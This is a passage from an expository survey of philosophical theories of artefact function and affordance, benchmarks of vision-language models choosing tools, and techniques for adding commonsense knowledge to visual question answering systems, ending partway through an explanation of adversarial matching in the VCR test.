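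Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, accepts Millikan's approach for artefacts but rejects the idea that their functions depend on their makers' intentions. Eaton's view and the intention-based view could imply different functions for a wall-mounted bottle opener that customers buy only as a coat hook, if the company keeps making it without knowing why it sells. The company intends it for opening bottles, but it stays in production because it holds coats. A photograph of one in its packaging would not show why it stays in production, and would show the company's intention only if the packaging stated it.

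### Purpose or present capacity?

Robert Cummins defended a rival account in *Functional analysis* (1975). He objects that philosophers had assumed that a function must explain why a thing is there. He thinks functions explain how a larger system manages to do something, and a part's function is what it contributes. *Rethinking Biological Functions* illustrates the difference with the heart. On Cummins's account, generating pressure waves can be a function of the heart because of the role the waves play in a larger system. On the historical account it is not, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood.

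On this account, a stone holding a door open functions as a doorstop, whatever its history. A camera can record the stone's size, its position and the angle of the door. But some capacities depend on things a camera cannot record, such as whether a torch has batteries or a rope has rotted inside. A viewer has to estimate these from cues and general knowledge, so judging function still requires common sense.

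The two accounts may explain different things. Griffiths notes that Cummins was interested in how complex capacities work and was not trying to separate proper functions from other effects. Both accounts are useful for questions about images. If an image shows a cracked plunger, we can say what it is for from a fact about plungers in general, which is that they clear blocked drains. To say whether this plunger will work, we also have to consider the crack.

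### Can people see affordances directly?

The psychologist James Gibson, who coined the word "affordance", argued in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) that people perceive affordances directly, without first identifying a chair and then inferring that they could sit on it. As they move, the light reaching their eyes changes in ways that depend on the layout of the surfaces around them. Gibson believed that this light contains enough information to show that a surface is level, firm and at the right height for the observer to sit on. If so, someone who doesn't know what a stump is can still see that it affords sitting.

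An experiment by Fang and He, described by Zhu and colleagues, gives this view some support. The researchers showed people pictures of tools and faces, but used a changing high-contrast pattern to keep them from consciously seeing the pictures. Brain areas in the dorsal pathway, which helps to guide action, still responded to the tools but not to the faces. The ventral pathway, which is more important for recognising things, hardly responded to either. The brain may therefore register that something is graspable before a person has identified it, though this falls well short of working out what a tool is for.

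The upside-down ketchup bottle is harder for Gibson to explain. A viewer might see directly that the bottle is the right width for a hand and that its cap is flat enough to stand on. But to see why standing it that way is useful, the viewer has to know that the bottle holds thick sauce that flows slowly, and that the opening is in the cap. A full opaque bottle looks the same as an empty one. Some makers also design bottles to stand on their caps and print the label to match. The designer then had the idea of using gravity, and whoever put the bottle on the table may not have thought about it. A viewer who knows about such bottles would check which way up the label is.

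Gibson's theory works better for a stone used as a hammer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2011) calls natural objects that people use as tools "naturefacts". Nobody made the stone for a purpose, and recognising it as a stone gives little hint that it can crack nuts. But its size and rounded shape show that a person could hold and swing it. Its weight and hardness are less certain, because pumice and granite can look alike in a poor photograph. Gibson could fairly reply that his theory is about people who can walk up to the stone and lift it, which someone looking at a photograph cannot do.

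If someone keeps the stone on a workbench because it cracks nuts well, the stone satisfies Wright's definition and arguably has a purpose after all. Broken shells around it would be a cue that it is kept for this reason.

Gibson also said that, for people in a community with a postal system, a postbox affords posting letters. Someone who had never heard of the post could see from the box's shape that a letter would fit through the slot, but not that anyone would collect it. Gibson's claim is more convincing for affordances that depend on visible shape and the observer's body than for those that depend on hidden contents or social arrangements.

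### Working out which object would make a good hammer

Zhu, Zhao and Zhu, in *Understanding Tools* (2015), built a program that chooses tools by calculating what they would do. It learns a task such as cracking a nut from one video, recorded with a camera that also measures depth:

1. The program reconstructs the tools in three dimensions and tracks the person's hand. It records where the hand holds the chosen tool and which part of the tool touches the nut.
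2. It calculates physical quantities for this use. An object's volume and material give its mass, and its path gives its acceleration. Mass times acceleration gives force, and force divided by contact area gives pressure.
3. It imagines many alternatives, with other tools, grips and movements, and calculates the same quantities for them.
4. It looks for a quantity that few of the alternatives could have increased, on the assumption that the person made a nearly optimal choice.
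5. Given new objects, it imagines ways of using each one and ranks the objects by that quantity.

If the person passed over a heavier tool, for example, mass alone probably wasn't what mattered. More formally, the program gives each possible use a score:

score = ω · φ

Here φ is a list of physical quantities for that use and ω is a list of weights. The program learns by finding weights that score the person's choice above as many of the alternatives as possible. Because it had only one demonstration to learn from, the researchers limited it to one quantity for the part the hand holds and one for the part that does the work.

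The program selected force for cracking nuts. Most of the 40 people the researchers asked also thought force and momentum mattered for cracking nuts, and pressure for chopping wood. An axe's edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area, and a tenth of the area gives ten times the pressure.

The researchers then compared the program's rankings of objects with the average rankings of four people, and the table gives the correlations. The "random use" columns show how well the program did when it held and moved each object at random.

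| Task | Tools: random use | Tools: inferred use | Household objects: random use | Household objects: inferred use | Stones: random use | Stones: inferred use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop wood | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Shovel dirt | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Paint a wall | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Working out how best to grip and move an object improved the ranking in seven of the nine cases. When people supplied the best way to use each tool for chopping wood, the correlation rose further, from 0.48 to 0.83. However, the results are very uneven, and the comparison involved only four people. The program may have done badly on painting because none of its 13 physical concepts measures how well a surface holds paint.

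The program needs no labels for the objects it ranks, and can pick a wooden table leg as a hammer. Its designers supplied its general knowledge in the form of physics formulas and a collection of typical grips and arm movements. It cannot determine that the leg was for holding up a table, because it calculates only affordances, the ways an object can be used. It also handles only rigid objects that fit in one hand, which rules out scissors.

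Robotics researchers have since tried to specify less by hand. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) explains that earlier affordance methods were hard to extend to different tools because robots had to collect so much experience. It uses a language model's knowledge of tools instead.

### How well vision-language models choose tools

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on more than 1,000 images. Each image shows several numbered objects, and the model has to give the numbers of those it would use for a task, or answer "None" if nothing is suitable. Five people also took the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5, which had the highest overall score of any model.

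| What the question required | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the usual tool for a task | 90.2 | 91.7–96.2 |
| Choosing the tool with the right property, such as resistance to heat | 63.8 | 87.8–93.6 |
| Choosing several things that work together, such as a remote control and batteries | 50.4 | 85.1–90.8 |
| Noticing that the obvious tool is broken | 36.8 | 90.4–94.0 |
| Improvising, such as turning a screw with a coin | 46.0 | 81.7–89.1 |
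| All questions | 62.2 | 87.9–93.2 |

GPT-5 nearly matched people when it only had to know what a tool was for. It did worst when the right kind of tool was present but damaged, like the cracked plunger. It often gave the general purpose of plungers when the question was about what the one in the picture could do.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to a shallow understanding of tools, but their follow-up experiment suggests that the models also missed visual details. GPT-5's score on damaged tools rose to 54.8 per cent when an object detector cropped out each object so that the model could process it separately, even though cropping did not change what the model knew about tools. High scores on these questions can be misleading, because a small model called Prismatic-7B reached 56.0 per cent mainly by answering "None" to almost everything.

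In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder test with 2,510 mostly computer-generated scenes from workshops, kitchens and similar places. Each scene contains 8.6 tools on average, about three of which are needed for the task, usually in a particular order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but chose exactly the right tools in an acceptable order only 21.0 per cent of the time. Its most common error was replacing a necessary tool with another object, often one with a similar function.

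Ma and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a lack of functional common sense rather than poor perception. Their analysis of 100 of Gemini's failures only partly supports this. Of the necessary tools that Gemini left out, it had recognised 41.3 per cent when asked to list everything in the scene, so it presumably failed to infer their use. It had not recognised the other 58.7 per cent, although most were clearly visible. Ma and colleagues also point out that a specialised detector found 70.5 per cent of the tools, against about 57 per cent for Gemini, but the detector was given a list of the tools to look for.

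The official answers are also debatable. A member of the research team who tried 100 of the tasks matched the official answer on 38 per cent of them, and on 75 per cent of those about familiar subjects. Even on familiar subjects, some of the choices that didn't match might have worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped decide which answers were correct, which may have given it an advantage.

Two tests from May 2026 focus on unusual uses of objects. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) lets models look at a whole scene, then at single objects, then at close-ups of their parts. A model might have to discover that the serrated edge of a key can cut the tape on a box. Even the strongest models solved fewer than 25 per cent of the tasks. They focused on conspicuous but irrelevant objects, did not examine the important part, or gave objects properties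 that the images did not show. *CreativityBench* (2026) sets similar problems in text alone, and models still often choose the wrong part or physical mechanism, so errors in image recognition cannot fully explain the failures.

Newer models do much better on a more lenient test. For *ToolDex*, Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed people doing tasks such as stirring coffee and crushing nuts, sometimes with improvised tools. They asked models to list every object that could do the job and counted an answer as correct if the list included the tool the person had used. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 80 per cent.

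The models also had to draw a box around the tool. Elmoghany and colleagues scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.891. Gemini 3.1 Pro named a correct tool 78.1 per cent of the time, but its boxes averaged only 0.010. Elmoghany and colleagues take this as a sign that it reasons about tools much better than it locates objects. A score so close to zero might also mean that the model wrote its coordinates in a format the researchers didn't expect.

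A long list of tools makes a correct answer more likely, but this way of scoring can also be too strict. Several models listed a rolling pin for crushing nuts when the person in the film had used a mortar and pestle. A model that listed only the rolling pin would have scored zero, even though a rolling pin also works.

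## How commonsense knowledge is supplied to a vision system, and how much it helps

A model can suggest a rolling pin for crushing nuts only if it has learned what rolling pins can do. Researchers have supplied vision systems with such knowledge in four main ways. The first three connect the system to a graph of facts, to a model that generates inferences about everyday events, or to a language model that reads a description of the image. The fourth is to train a vision-language model that holds the knowledge in its weights, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns.

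The question "Why is the man holding an umbrella indoors?", from Mahmud and colleagues, helps to compare these methods. They suggest that someone may be simulating rain or using the umbrella as a prop for a photograph. The man might also be drying it or standing under a leak. Suppose he is posing for a portrait and the image shows a studio lamp behind him.

### What OK-VQA and A-OKVQA measure

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of questions about photographs. For the older one, *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to write questions that would fool a "smart robot" and that required knowledge from outside the image. They rejected more than half of the 86,700 questions, including those that only required counting or made no sense. They also limited how often the same answer could occur, because many photographs of snow came with the question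 "What season is it?", and were left with 14,055 questions. Five people answered each question. A system gets full credit for an answer at least two of them gave and partial credit for an answer only one gave.

OK-VQA tests both common sense and encyclopaedic knowledge. One question requires knowing which American president people associate with the teddy bear in the picture, a fact that can be looked up. Another, about a picture of a church, requires knowing that Christian services usually take place on Sundays. Marino and colleagues sorted the questions by subject, such as cooking or vehicles, so their categories don't show how many require encyclopaedic knowledge.

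*Select, Substitute, Search* (2021) found that 18 per cent of OK-VQA questions require detecting objects and then reasoning over an outside source of knowledge, 7 per cent require only reading text in the image, and 12 per cent call for opinion or speculation. The rest follow no clear pattern. The 18 per cent roughly indicates how much of OK-VQA is encyclopaedic, although an outside source can also contain common sense. For KB-VQA, an older and smaller test, *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) gives a direct count: 1,256 questions need no outside information, 883 need common sense and 263 need a knowledge base.

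*A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) contains about 25,000 questions that a system generally cannot answer just by querying a knowledge base, because they also require reasoning about the scene. This makes it the better test for questions like the one about the umbrella. It has an open-ended version and an easier multiple-choice version, so scores on the two are not comparable.

### Looking up facts in a graph

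ConceptNet is a large collection of everyday facts in the form of a graph. Its nodes are words or short phrases, and labelled links connect them, as in "reptile – is a – animal". Each link has a confidence score, as Aditya, Yang and Baral (2019) explain in *Integrating Knowledge and Reasoning in Image Understanding*. A simple system could use such a graph to answer the umbrella question in three steps:

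1. A detector labels the objects: man, umbrella, lamp, carpet.
2. The program looks up each label. "Umbrella" might return "used for keeping off rain" and "found in a shop", and "lamp" might return "used for light".
3. The program combines the facts with the labels and answers "To keep off the rain".

The answer is wrong because the graph gives the usual purpose of an umbrella and the question is about an exception. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) illustrates OK-VQA with the question "Why are people wearing helmets?" The same method would do well on that question because people nearly always wear helmets for their usual purpose.

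A general fact can also lead to too strong a conclusion about a particular case. Mahmud and colleagues describe a picture of a cat beside a half-full bowl of white liquid. From the fact that cats drink milk, their example system reasonably infers that the liquid is probably milk. It also infers that the cat is drinking and is thirsty, but a cat can sit beside a bowl of milk without being either. The fact makes drinking more likely before the viewer looks closely, but the viewer has to check the image to see whether the cat's tongue is in the bowl.

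Some systems allow for exceptions by giving their rules weights. Aditya and colleagues describe one that included the rule "if something has a saddle, one can sit on it", with a weight of 0.82. It was a Markov logic network, which calculates the probability of a possible state of affairs x as follows:

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in x that satisfy it. If nothing else changes, one more case that satisfies the saddle rule makes a state of affairs about 2.3 (e^0.82) times as probable. Evidence that the man is indoors could therefore outweigh a rule linking umbrellas to rain. But the system would also need a rule linking umbrellas and studio lamps to photography, and writing down every such rule in advance is hard.

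In *KRISP*, Marino, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested how much a knowledge graph helps a neural network. They combined facts from ConceptNet and three other sources, including DBpedia, which is based on Wikipedia and so is largely encyclopaedic. They kept only concepts that appeared in the training questions and answers or that their image classifiers could recognise. The resulting graph had about 8,000 concepts and 36,000 links.

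For each question, KRISP marks the concepts that appear in the question and those that the classifiers detect in the image. A neural network then passes information along the links between concepts, so that "umbrella" can raise the score of "rain". A second network processes the image and question together. It starts from BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, so it already contains some general knowledge. KRISP returns the answer with the highest score from either network.

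| Version of KRISP | Score on OK-VQA |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 32.31 |
| Random links instead of facts | 30.15 |
| No graph | 29.26 |
| Graph, but no earlier training on text | 26.28 |
| No graph and no earlier training on text | 21.82 |

Adding the graph improved the score by 3.05 points. A graph with random links improved it by 0.89 points, so the extra network accounted for a small part of the gain and the facts themselves for about 2.2 points. BERT's earlier training on text added 6 points with the graph and 7.4 without it. That training also taught BERT to process language, so not all of this gain came from knowledge of the world.

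The graph raised the score more (by 4.46 points) when the network had not learned from text, which suggests that the knowledge in the graph partly overlaps with what a network learns from text. The gain also shrank when Marino and colleagues first trained both versions on a much larger set of ordinary questions about photographs. The network then scored 37.10 without the graph and 38.90 with it.

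The graph seems to have helped most with unusual answers. KRISP gave 780 different correct answers, against 719 for the version without a graph. A fact that is rare in training text may be hard for a network to learn, but a graph stores it as one link, like any other fact. Links can also lead to wrong answers. KRISP identified a woman in the navy as a marine, and Marino and colleagues suspect that facts about navy as a colour caused the error.

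### Generating inferences about everyday events

A lookup returns the same facts about umbrellas whether the man is in a street or a studio. To get knowledge that fits the situation, *VLC-BERT* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2022) used a language model called COMET. Its training data included ConceptNet and ATOMIC, a collection of 1.33 million statements about the causes and effects of everyday events and the mental states of the people involved. COMET learned to complete such statements for events that neither collection contains. Unlike *VisualCOMET*, it takes only text as input.

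VLC-BERT would process the umbrella question like this:

1. It turns the question into the beginning of a statement, such as "The man is holding an umbrella indoors because".
2. It adds the two objects that a detector is most confident about, perhaps "with person and umbrella".
3. COMET generates five inferences for each of 30 types of relation, 150 in all. They might include "he wanted to stay dry" and "he needed to open the umbrella".
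4. Another model ranks the inferences by how well they suit the question and keeps five.
5. The main network combines these with the question and the image, then chooses an answer from a fixed list.

If the lamp is not one of the two objects, COMET's input gives no basis for an inference about photography. Ravi and colleagues limited the number of objects because longer lists made the inferences noisier. The main network still receives the image, including the lamp, but it has to connect the lamp to photography without an inference from COMET.

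Ravi and colleagues found that adding COMET raised the score on OK-VQA from 42.29 to 43.14, and on open-ended A-OKVQA from 43.46 to 44.95. Many of the questions don't need common sense, so they also compared scores after removing questions that seemed factual, numerical or purely visual, for example because they contained a name or the words "left of". On the remaining questions, COMET raised the A-OKVQA score from 46.52 to 49.53, but the gain on OK-VQA was still only 0.8 points. The filter relied on simple signs such as names and numbers, so it probably removed some questions that need common sense and kept some that don't.

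The benefit of the inferences also depended on how the network received them. When Ravi and colleagues added all the inferences word by word, the A-OKVQA score was 43.44, no better than without COMET. The score improved only when they compressed each inference into a single vector and let the network learn which ones to use.

### Describing the image to a language model

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was trained on far more text than BERT but could not process images. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) therefore used another program to describe each image in words. Their system, PICa, gives GPT-3 the description, the question and up to 16 other questions with their answers as examples.

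For the umbrella question, GPT-3 might receive the caption "A man holding an umbrella in a living room". It could generate several reasons, because its training text included leaks, superstitions and photo shoots, but nothing in this caption would favour the photo shoot. The caption "A man posing with an umbrella in front of a studio lamp" would make the photo shoot easy to infer.

Yang and colleagues varied the description while keeping GPT-3 the same.

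| Description of the image | Score on OK-VQA |
|---|---|
| None (blind baseline) | 30.1 |
| Caption written by a program | 46.9 |
| The same caption with a list of detected items | 48.0 |
| One caption written by a person | 48.7 |
| Five captions written by people | 53.3 |

PICa's score of 48.0 was well above the previous best of 39.4, which came from a system that used Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images. The best system in the original OK-VQA paper used both the images and Wikipedia and scored 27.8, which was lower than even the blind baseline. GPT-3's general knowledge probably explains much of this, along with its skill at guessing what people tend to ask about photographs.

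The worked examples also made a large difference. Without any, GPT-3 scored only 17.7 when given a caption written by a program, perhaps because it often phrased answers differently from the annotators. The comparison with earlier systems therefore measures more than knowledge.

The last row is the most informative for the argument about recognition, because GPT-3 had the same knowledge throughout, yet five human captions raised its score 5.3 points above the best automatic description. PICa also had trouble with details that captions leave out. On a test mainly about visible details, it scored 56.1, while a system trained for the task scored 73.8. In one case it gave the colour of a red jacket as black. When asked in another why a cow was lying down, it answered "tired". The caption mentioned only cows in a barn, one standing and one lying down, but the answer got full credit because several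 annotators had guessed the same.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can take the umbrella photograph and the question together and answer that the man is posing for a portrait. Because the model works directly from the photograph, no intermediate step can leave out the lamp, but mistakes are harder to trace. If the model answers "To keep off the rain", it may have failed to detect the lamp, or detected it but failed to connect it with photography.

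In *ViCor*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with giving captions to a language model. They used multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and from VCR, the test of film scenes by Zellers and colleagues. GPT-3.5 first sorted the questions into those about the literal content of the image and those that required an inference. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, then answered them by scoring how well each option matched the image, while GPT-3.5 answered them by reading a caption and choosing an option.

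On average across both tests, BLIP-2 did better on literal questions (63.6 against 56.0 per cent) and GPT-3.5 on inference questions (53.6 against 50.5). Zhou and colleagues concluded that vision-language models are better at understanding what an image shows and language models are better at drawing conclusions from it. The results for each test support this less clearly. The table combines Zhou and colleagues' figures for questions on which GPT-3.5 was confident and those on which it was not, weighted by the number of questions.

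| Method | A-OKVQA, literal | A-OKVQA, inference | VCR, literal | VCR, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with the image | 69.7 | 53.1 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with a caption | 63.1 | 64.1 | 49.1 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with a caption and requested details | 70.1 | 70.8 | 59.4 | 53.1 |

GPT-3.5 with a caption scored 11 points higher than BLIP-2 on the A-OKVQA inference questions, but 5 points lower on those from VCR. VCR questions are about particular people in complicated scenes, and a one-sentence caption may leave out which person is doing what. GPT-3.5 also sorted the questions imperfectly, classifying "What is person in the middle standing up to do?" as literal although it is about an intention.

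The bottom row shows the results when GPT-3.5 could request more visual information. In one example, the question is why a woman is holding an umbrella at an outdoor table. The caption doesn't mention the weather, so GPT-3.5 first answers that she is blocking the sun. It then identifies the weather as missing information, another model reports that it is rainy, and GPT-3.5 changes its answer to keeping off the rain. For the man indoors, the equivalent missing information would be what equipment is in the room.

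These details raised GPT-3.5's scores on inference questions by 7 points on A-OKVQA and 10 on VCR. The improvement depended on both recognition and the language model's existing knowledge, which determined what to look for.

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 while keeping the method the same also helped. With captions alone, the score on A-OKVQA rose from 63.3 to 70.3 per cent. GPT-4 may contain more commonsense knowledge, but it may also make better use of the knowledge both models contain.

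Researchers cannot simply delete common sense from a vision-language model to measure its contribution. In the closest experiment here, KRISP scored about 6 points lower without BERT's training on text. Such a comparison requires training a second network, which is affordable for one with 116 million weights but very expensive for one with hundreds of billions.

Scores on multiple-choice A-OKVQA rose quickly, from 60.3 per cent for GPV-2 in 2022 to 81.0 per cent for InstructBLIP, a vision-language model with relevant training, in 2023. ViCor, which used GPT-4 and was not trained on the test's own questions, reached 75.6 per cent. These systems are much older than today's best models, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but do not indicate what current models can do.

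### What object labels, situations and inferences each add

The experiments so far asked systems for short answers, but *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) gave a language model the correct answer and had it write an explanation. In the diner scene, for example, the man is pointing out who ordered the pancakes. A good explanation is that the waitress is bringing food and doesn't know whose order is whose.

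The researchers used a small version of GPT-2 as the language model and tested three kinds of extra information about the image. Object labels were words such as "food" and "table". Situation frames named the main activity and each participant's role, for example who is surfing and on what. Commonsense inferences were *VisualCOMET*'s statements about intentions and about earlier and later events.

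Three people judged each explanation. The table gives the average percentage of judgements that the explanation supported the answer, for film scenes from VCR and for VQA-E, whose questions mostly require recognition. The last column gives the percentage of judgements that the explanation mentioned nothing unrelated to the image.

| Information added to the question and answer | VCR: supports the answer | VQA-E: supports the answer | VCR: fits the image |
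|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 47.2 | 61.1 |
| Object labels | 54.9 | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| Situation frame | 57.0 | 50.9 | 62.4 |
| Commonsense inferences | 60.9 | 53.5 | 70.2 |
| (Explanations from the datasets) | 87.2 | 66.5 | 91.7 |

Commonsense inferences helped most on VCR, where object labels hardly helped at all. However, there were only 244 VCR questions, so a gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. On VQA-E, object labels were the most useful of the three, as one would expect for questions about what is visible. Passing on the visual features of the objects and people in each role, instead of words, helped even more, raising the VQA-E score to 63.3.

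Marasović and colleagues added each kind of information separately, so the results don't show how much commonsense inferences would add for a model that already had the labels and the situation. *VisualCOMET* also had an advantage on VCR because it had learned from film stills in the same collection. Its inferences depended on the image, so part of the 7.8-point gain comes from better recognition of the scene and not from general knowledge.

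Some of the benefit came from the explanations sounding more convincing. When judges could not see the image, they accepted 70.6 per cent of the explanations that GPT-2 wrote for VCR without extra information. Adding *VisualCOMET*'s internal features, rather than its sentences, raised this by 10.6 points to 81.2 per cent. When judges could see the image, the same features raised acceptance by only 6.7 points, from 53.1 to 59.8 per cent.

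### Two meanings of "external" knowledge

Researchers often say questions like these require external knowledge, but "external" can mean outside the image or outside the model. Marino and colleagues used the first meaning when they selected questions for OK-VQA that nobody could answer from the image alone. Ravi and colleagues used the second when they contrasted external knowledge bases with the knowledge in GPT-3. *KRISP* uses the phrase "implicit external knowledge" for facts that are outside the image but stored in BERT.

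PICa shows that knowledge outside the image need not be outside the model. GPT-3 looked nothing up, yet PICa outscored earlier systems that drew on Wikipedia and ConceptNet. GPT-3 can fairly be described as an external store for the program that wrote the captions, but only if the two programs are treated as separate systems. That distinction is much less useful for a vision-language model, where the language model and image encoder are parts of one network.

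The boundary between a store and a model's weights is not sharp either. COMET was trained on the statements in ATOMIC and ConceptNet, and can produce similar statements that neither source contains. The knowledge began as an explicit list, became implicit in COMET's weights, and then reached VLC-BERT as new sentences generated outside VLC-BERT's own network.

Mahmud and colleagues divide the field's history into three periods, in which systems drew on fixed knowledge stores before 2019, then on retrieval, and from 2022 on knowledge held in model weights. This describes the general direction well, but the periods overlap. They place KRISP in the retrieval period, although it ran its network over a fixed graph and relied heavily on what BERT had learned. PICa was already using GPT-3 as its only general source of knowledge in 2021. In 2024, *GeReA* used a multimodal language model as its knowledge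 source, so that the image itself could help bring out relevant facts.

One reason for the shift is that large models removed the need to choose which facts to store and when to retrieve them, though they required far more computing power. VLC-BERT scored 43.14 on OK-VQA with 118 million weights, while a basic version of PICa scored 43.3 with 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. But VLC-BERT trained on thousands of OK-VQA questions, while PICa received only 16 examples at a time, so the comparison doesn't show that COMET could replace GPT-3.

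### When a separate store still helps

Stores of facts remained useful even with large models. A system called KAT combined GPT-3 with Wikidata, a database related to Wikipedia, and scored 54.4 on OK-VQA, 6.4 points more than PICa. The two systems also differed in other ways, so Wikidata may not account for the whole gain.

Besides being easier to inspect, retrieved knowledge can be newer than the model's training, as Mahmud and colleagues pointed out in 2026. Being up to date matters mainly for encyclopaedic knowledge, such as who owns a building, because commonsense knowledge, such as what people do with umbrellas, changes very little from year to year. Retrieval may help with common sense when a practice is rare or local, such as a custom that few texts describe.

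Retrieved knowledge can also make an answer worse. Mahmud and colleagues describe a medical system that finds obsolete treatment guidelines and treats them as current. They also note that ConceptNet contains stereotypes, such as a link between "doctor" and "male", which could lead a system to misidentify a female surgeon. A model can learn the same stereotype from its training text, but it is harder to find and remove in a model than in ConceptNet.

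Text also has gaps, known as reporting bias, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Ravi and colleagues note, for example, that people write about someone dying in an accident more readily than about someone eating. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) try to correct this bias with images. When asked how to butter toast, a text-only model failed to account for butter usually being too solid to dip toast into. Their system generates or retrieves a picture for such a question and uses it with the text. They report that it outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4, on several commonsense tests that contain no images.

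Park and colleagues also trained their system on hundreds of thousands of commonsense questions, so the pictures were not its only advantage. Many of these questions came from a version of ATOMIC, and others from VCR. The researchers used an automatic checker to assess whether each answer was plausible, and discarded about 15 per cent of the ATOMIC questions and 24 per cent of those from VCR. Some of the discarded VCR answers may have been correct, because the checker assessed only the text and some answers depend on the scene, such as whether a particular woman in a film is on a date.

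### Recalling facts from a picture and from a name

A model may have a fact in its weights and still fail to use it when it is shown the relevant object. In text, most facts are linked to the names of things. Marino and colleagues give the example of a picture of a sheep with the question "What is a female one of these called?" The word "ewe" is easy to find from "sheep", but the question doesn't contain the word "sheep", so the system has to get from the picture to the animal's name or some internal equivalent.

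The most direct test would be to ask a model the same question twice, once with a picture of the object and once with its name. If the model answered correctly only when given the name, it would have the knowledge but be unable to retrieve it when shown the picture. The experiments with GPT-3 come close to this test. Human captions named and described things more accurately than a program's captions, and GPT-3 answered more questions correctly with them, though its knowledge of the world was the same. However, GPT-3 was given only text, so its errors don't show how well a vision-language model can recall facts from an image.

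The 2026 tool experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some evidence about a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model did not choose some of the necessary tools, and it had failed to name more than half of these, so any knowledge attached to their names may have been of little use. It had named the rest and still did not choose them, so naming a tool from the picture was not enough either.

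## Telling an explanation based on the image from a plausible guess

A model can have the relevant facts and apply them correctly without using the picture. Shown the diner photograph, it might explain that the person is pointing out who ordered the pancakes, but someone who had only heard the scene described might well guess the same. The two explanations might be identical, so a reader could not tell which one was based on the photograph.

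### Removing the image and changing it

The usual check is a blind baseline, a model that gets the question without the image, to measure how well a model can do by guessing. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of answers that only appear to be based on an image, writes M(x, q) for model M's answer to question q about image x, and M(∅, q) for its answer to the same question with no image.

If a model gives different answers with and without the image, the image affected its answer. If the answers are the same, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed its guess. For example, people often ask "What season is it?" about photographs of snow, so a blind model, which answers without the image, could well guess winter, and a model that used the photograph would also answer winter. A blind baseline therefore shows how much a test rewards guessing, but not whether a model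 that had the image used it.

Changing the image is a more informative test, because a grounded answer would change if the relevant part of the image changed. If tulips replaced the snow in the photograph, a grounded answer about the season would change from winter to spring. If the server in the diner held a bill instead of pancakes, the person pointing would more likely be showing who is going to pay. Changing the tablecloth should not affect the explanation. A grounded answer can still be wrong, since a model might detect the bill and answer that the diner is accusing a companion of theft.

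In terms of Bayes' rule, a model that isn't given the image has only a prior, the probability of each explanation given the wording of the question. Viewers who can see the image should use that prior too, but a good prior is not evidence that a model understood the image.

### The Visual Commonsense Reasoning test

The film stills in several earlier experiments come from the Visual Commonsense Reasoning test (VCR), which *From Recognition to Cognition* introduced. It has about 290,000 multiple-choice questions on 110,000 stills. Paid workers saw each still with a short description of the clip it came from, and wrote up to three questions about it, each with an answer and a rationale explaining why the answer is right. They referred to people and objects by numbered tags that link to boxes in the image, so a system doesn't have to work out who "the man on the left" is.

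A system first chooses among four answers. For the diner image, Zellers and colleagues give four possible reasons for the pointing: the man is telling the server who ordered the pancakes, he has just told a joke, he feels accusatory, or he is giving directions. If the system chooses correctly, it then chooses among four rationales. The correct rationale is that the server is delivering food and might not know whose order is whose. One wrong rationale, that the person being pointed at already has the pancakes in front of him, fits the answer quite well, but the image shows the server still holding them.

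The main score counts a question as correct only if both choices are right. Random guessing would get both right about 6.2 per cent of the time (1/4 × 1/4).

### Adversarial matching

People who write wrong answers for a test tend to leave clues that those answers are wrong. In an earlier test of story endings, a model could pick the right ending 75 per cent of the time without being given the story, using features such as word choice and punctuation. Zellers and colleagues avoided this problem with adversarial matching, in which every wrong answer is the right answer to another question. Each answer appears four times in the test, once as the right option and three times as a wrong one.

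A good wrong answer has to suit the question without meaning the same as the right answer. The method gives each possible pairing of question i with the answer to question j a weight:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

P_rel is one language model's estimate of how likely rⱼ is to answer question qᵢ. P_sim is another model's estimate of how likely rⱼ is to mean the same as the right answer, rᵢ. The number λ sets how strongly to penalise similar meanings.

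Suppose the right answer is "To tell the server who ordered the pancakes", and we also have three answers to other questions. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Candidate | P_rel | P_sim | Weight if λ = 0.1 | Weight if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To show the server whose food it is | 0.9 | 0.999 | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| To give directions | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Because it is raining | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 |

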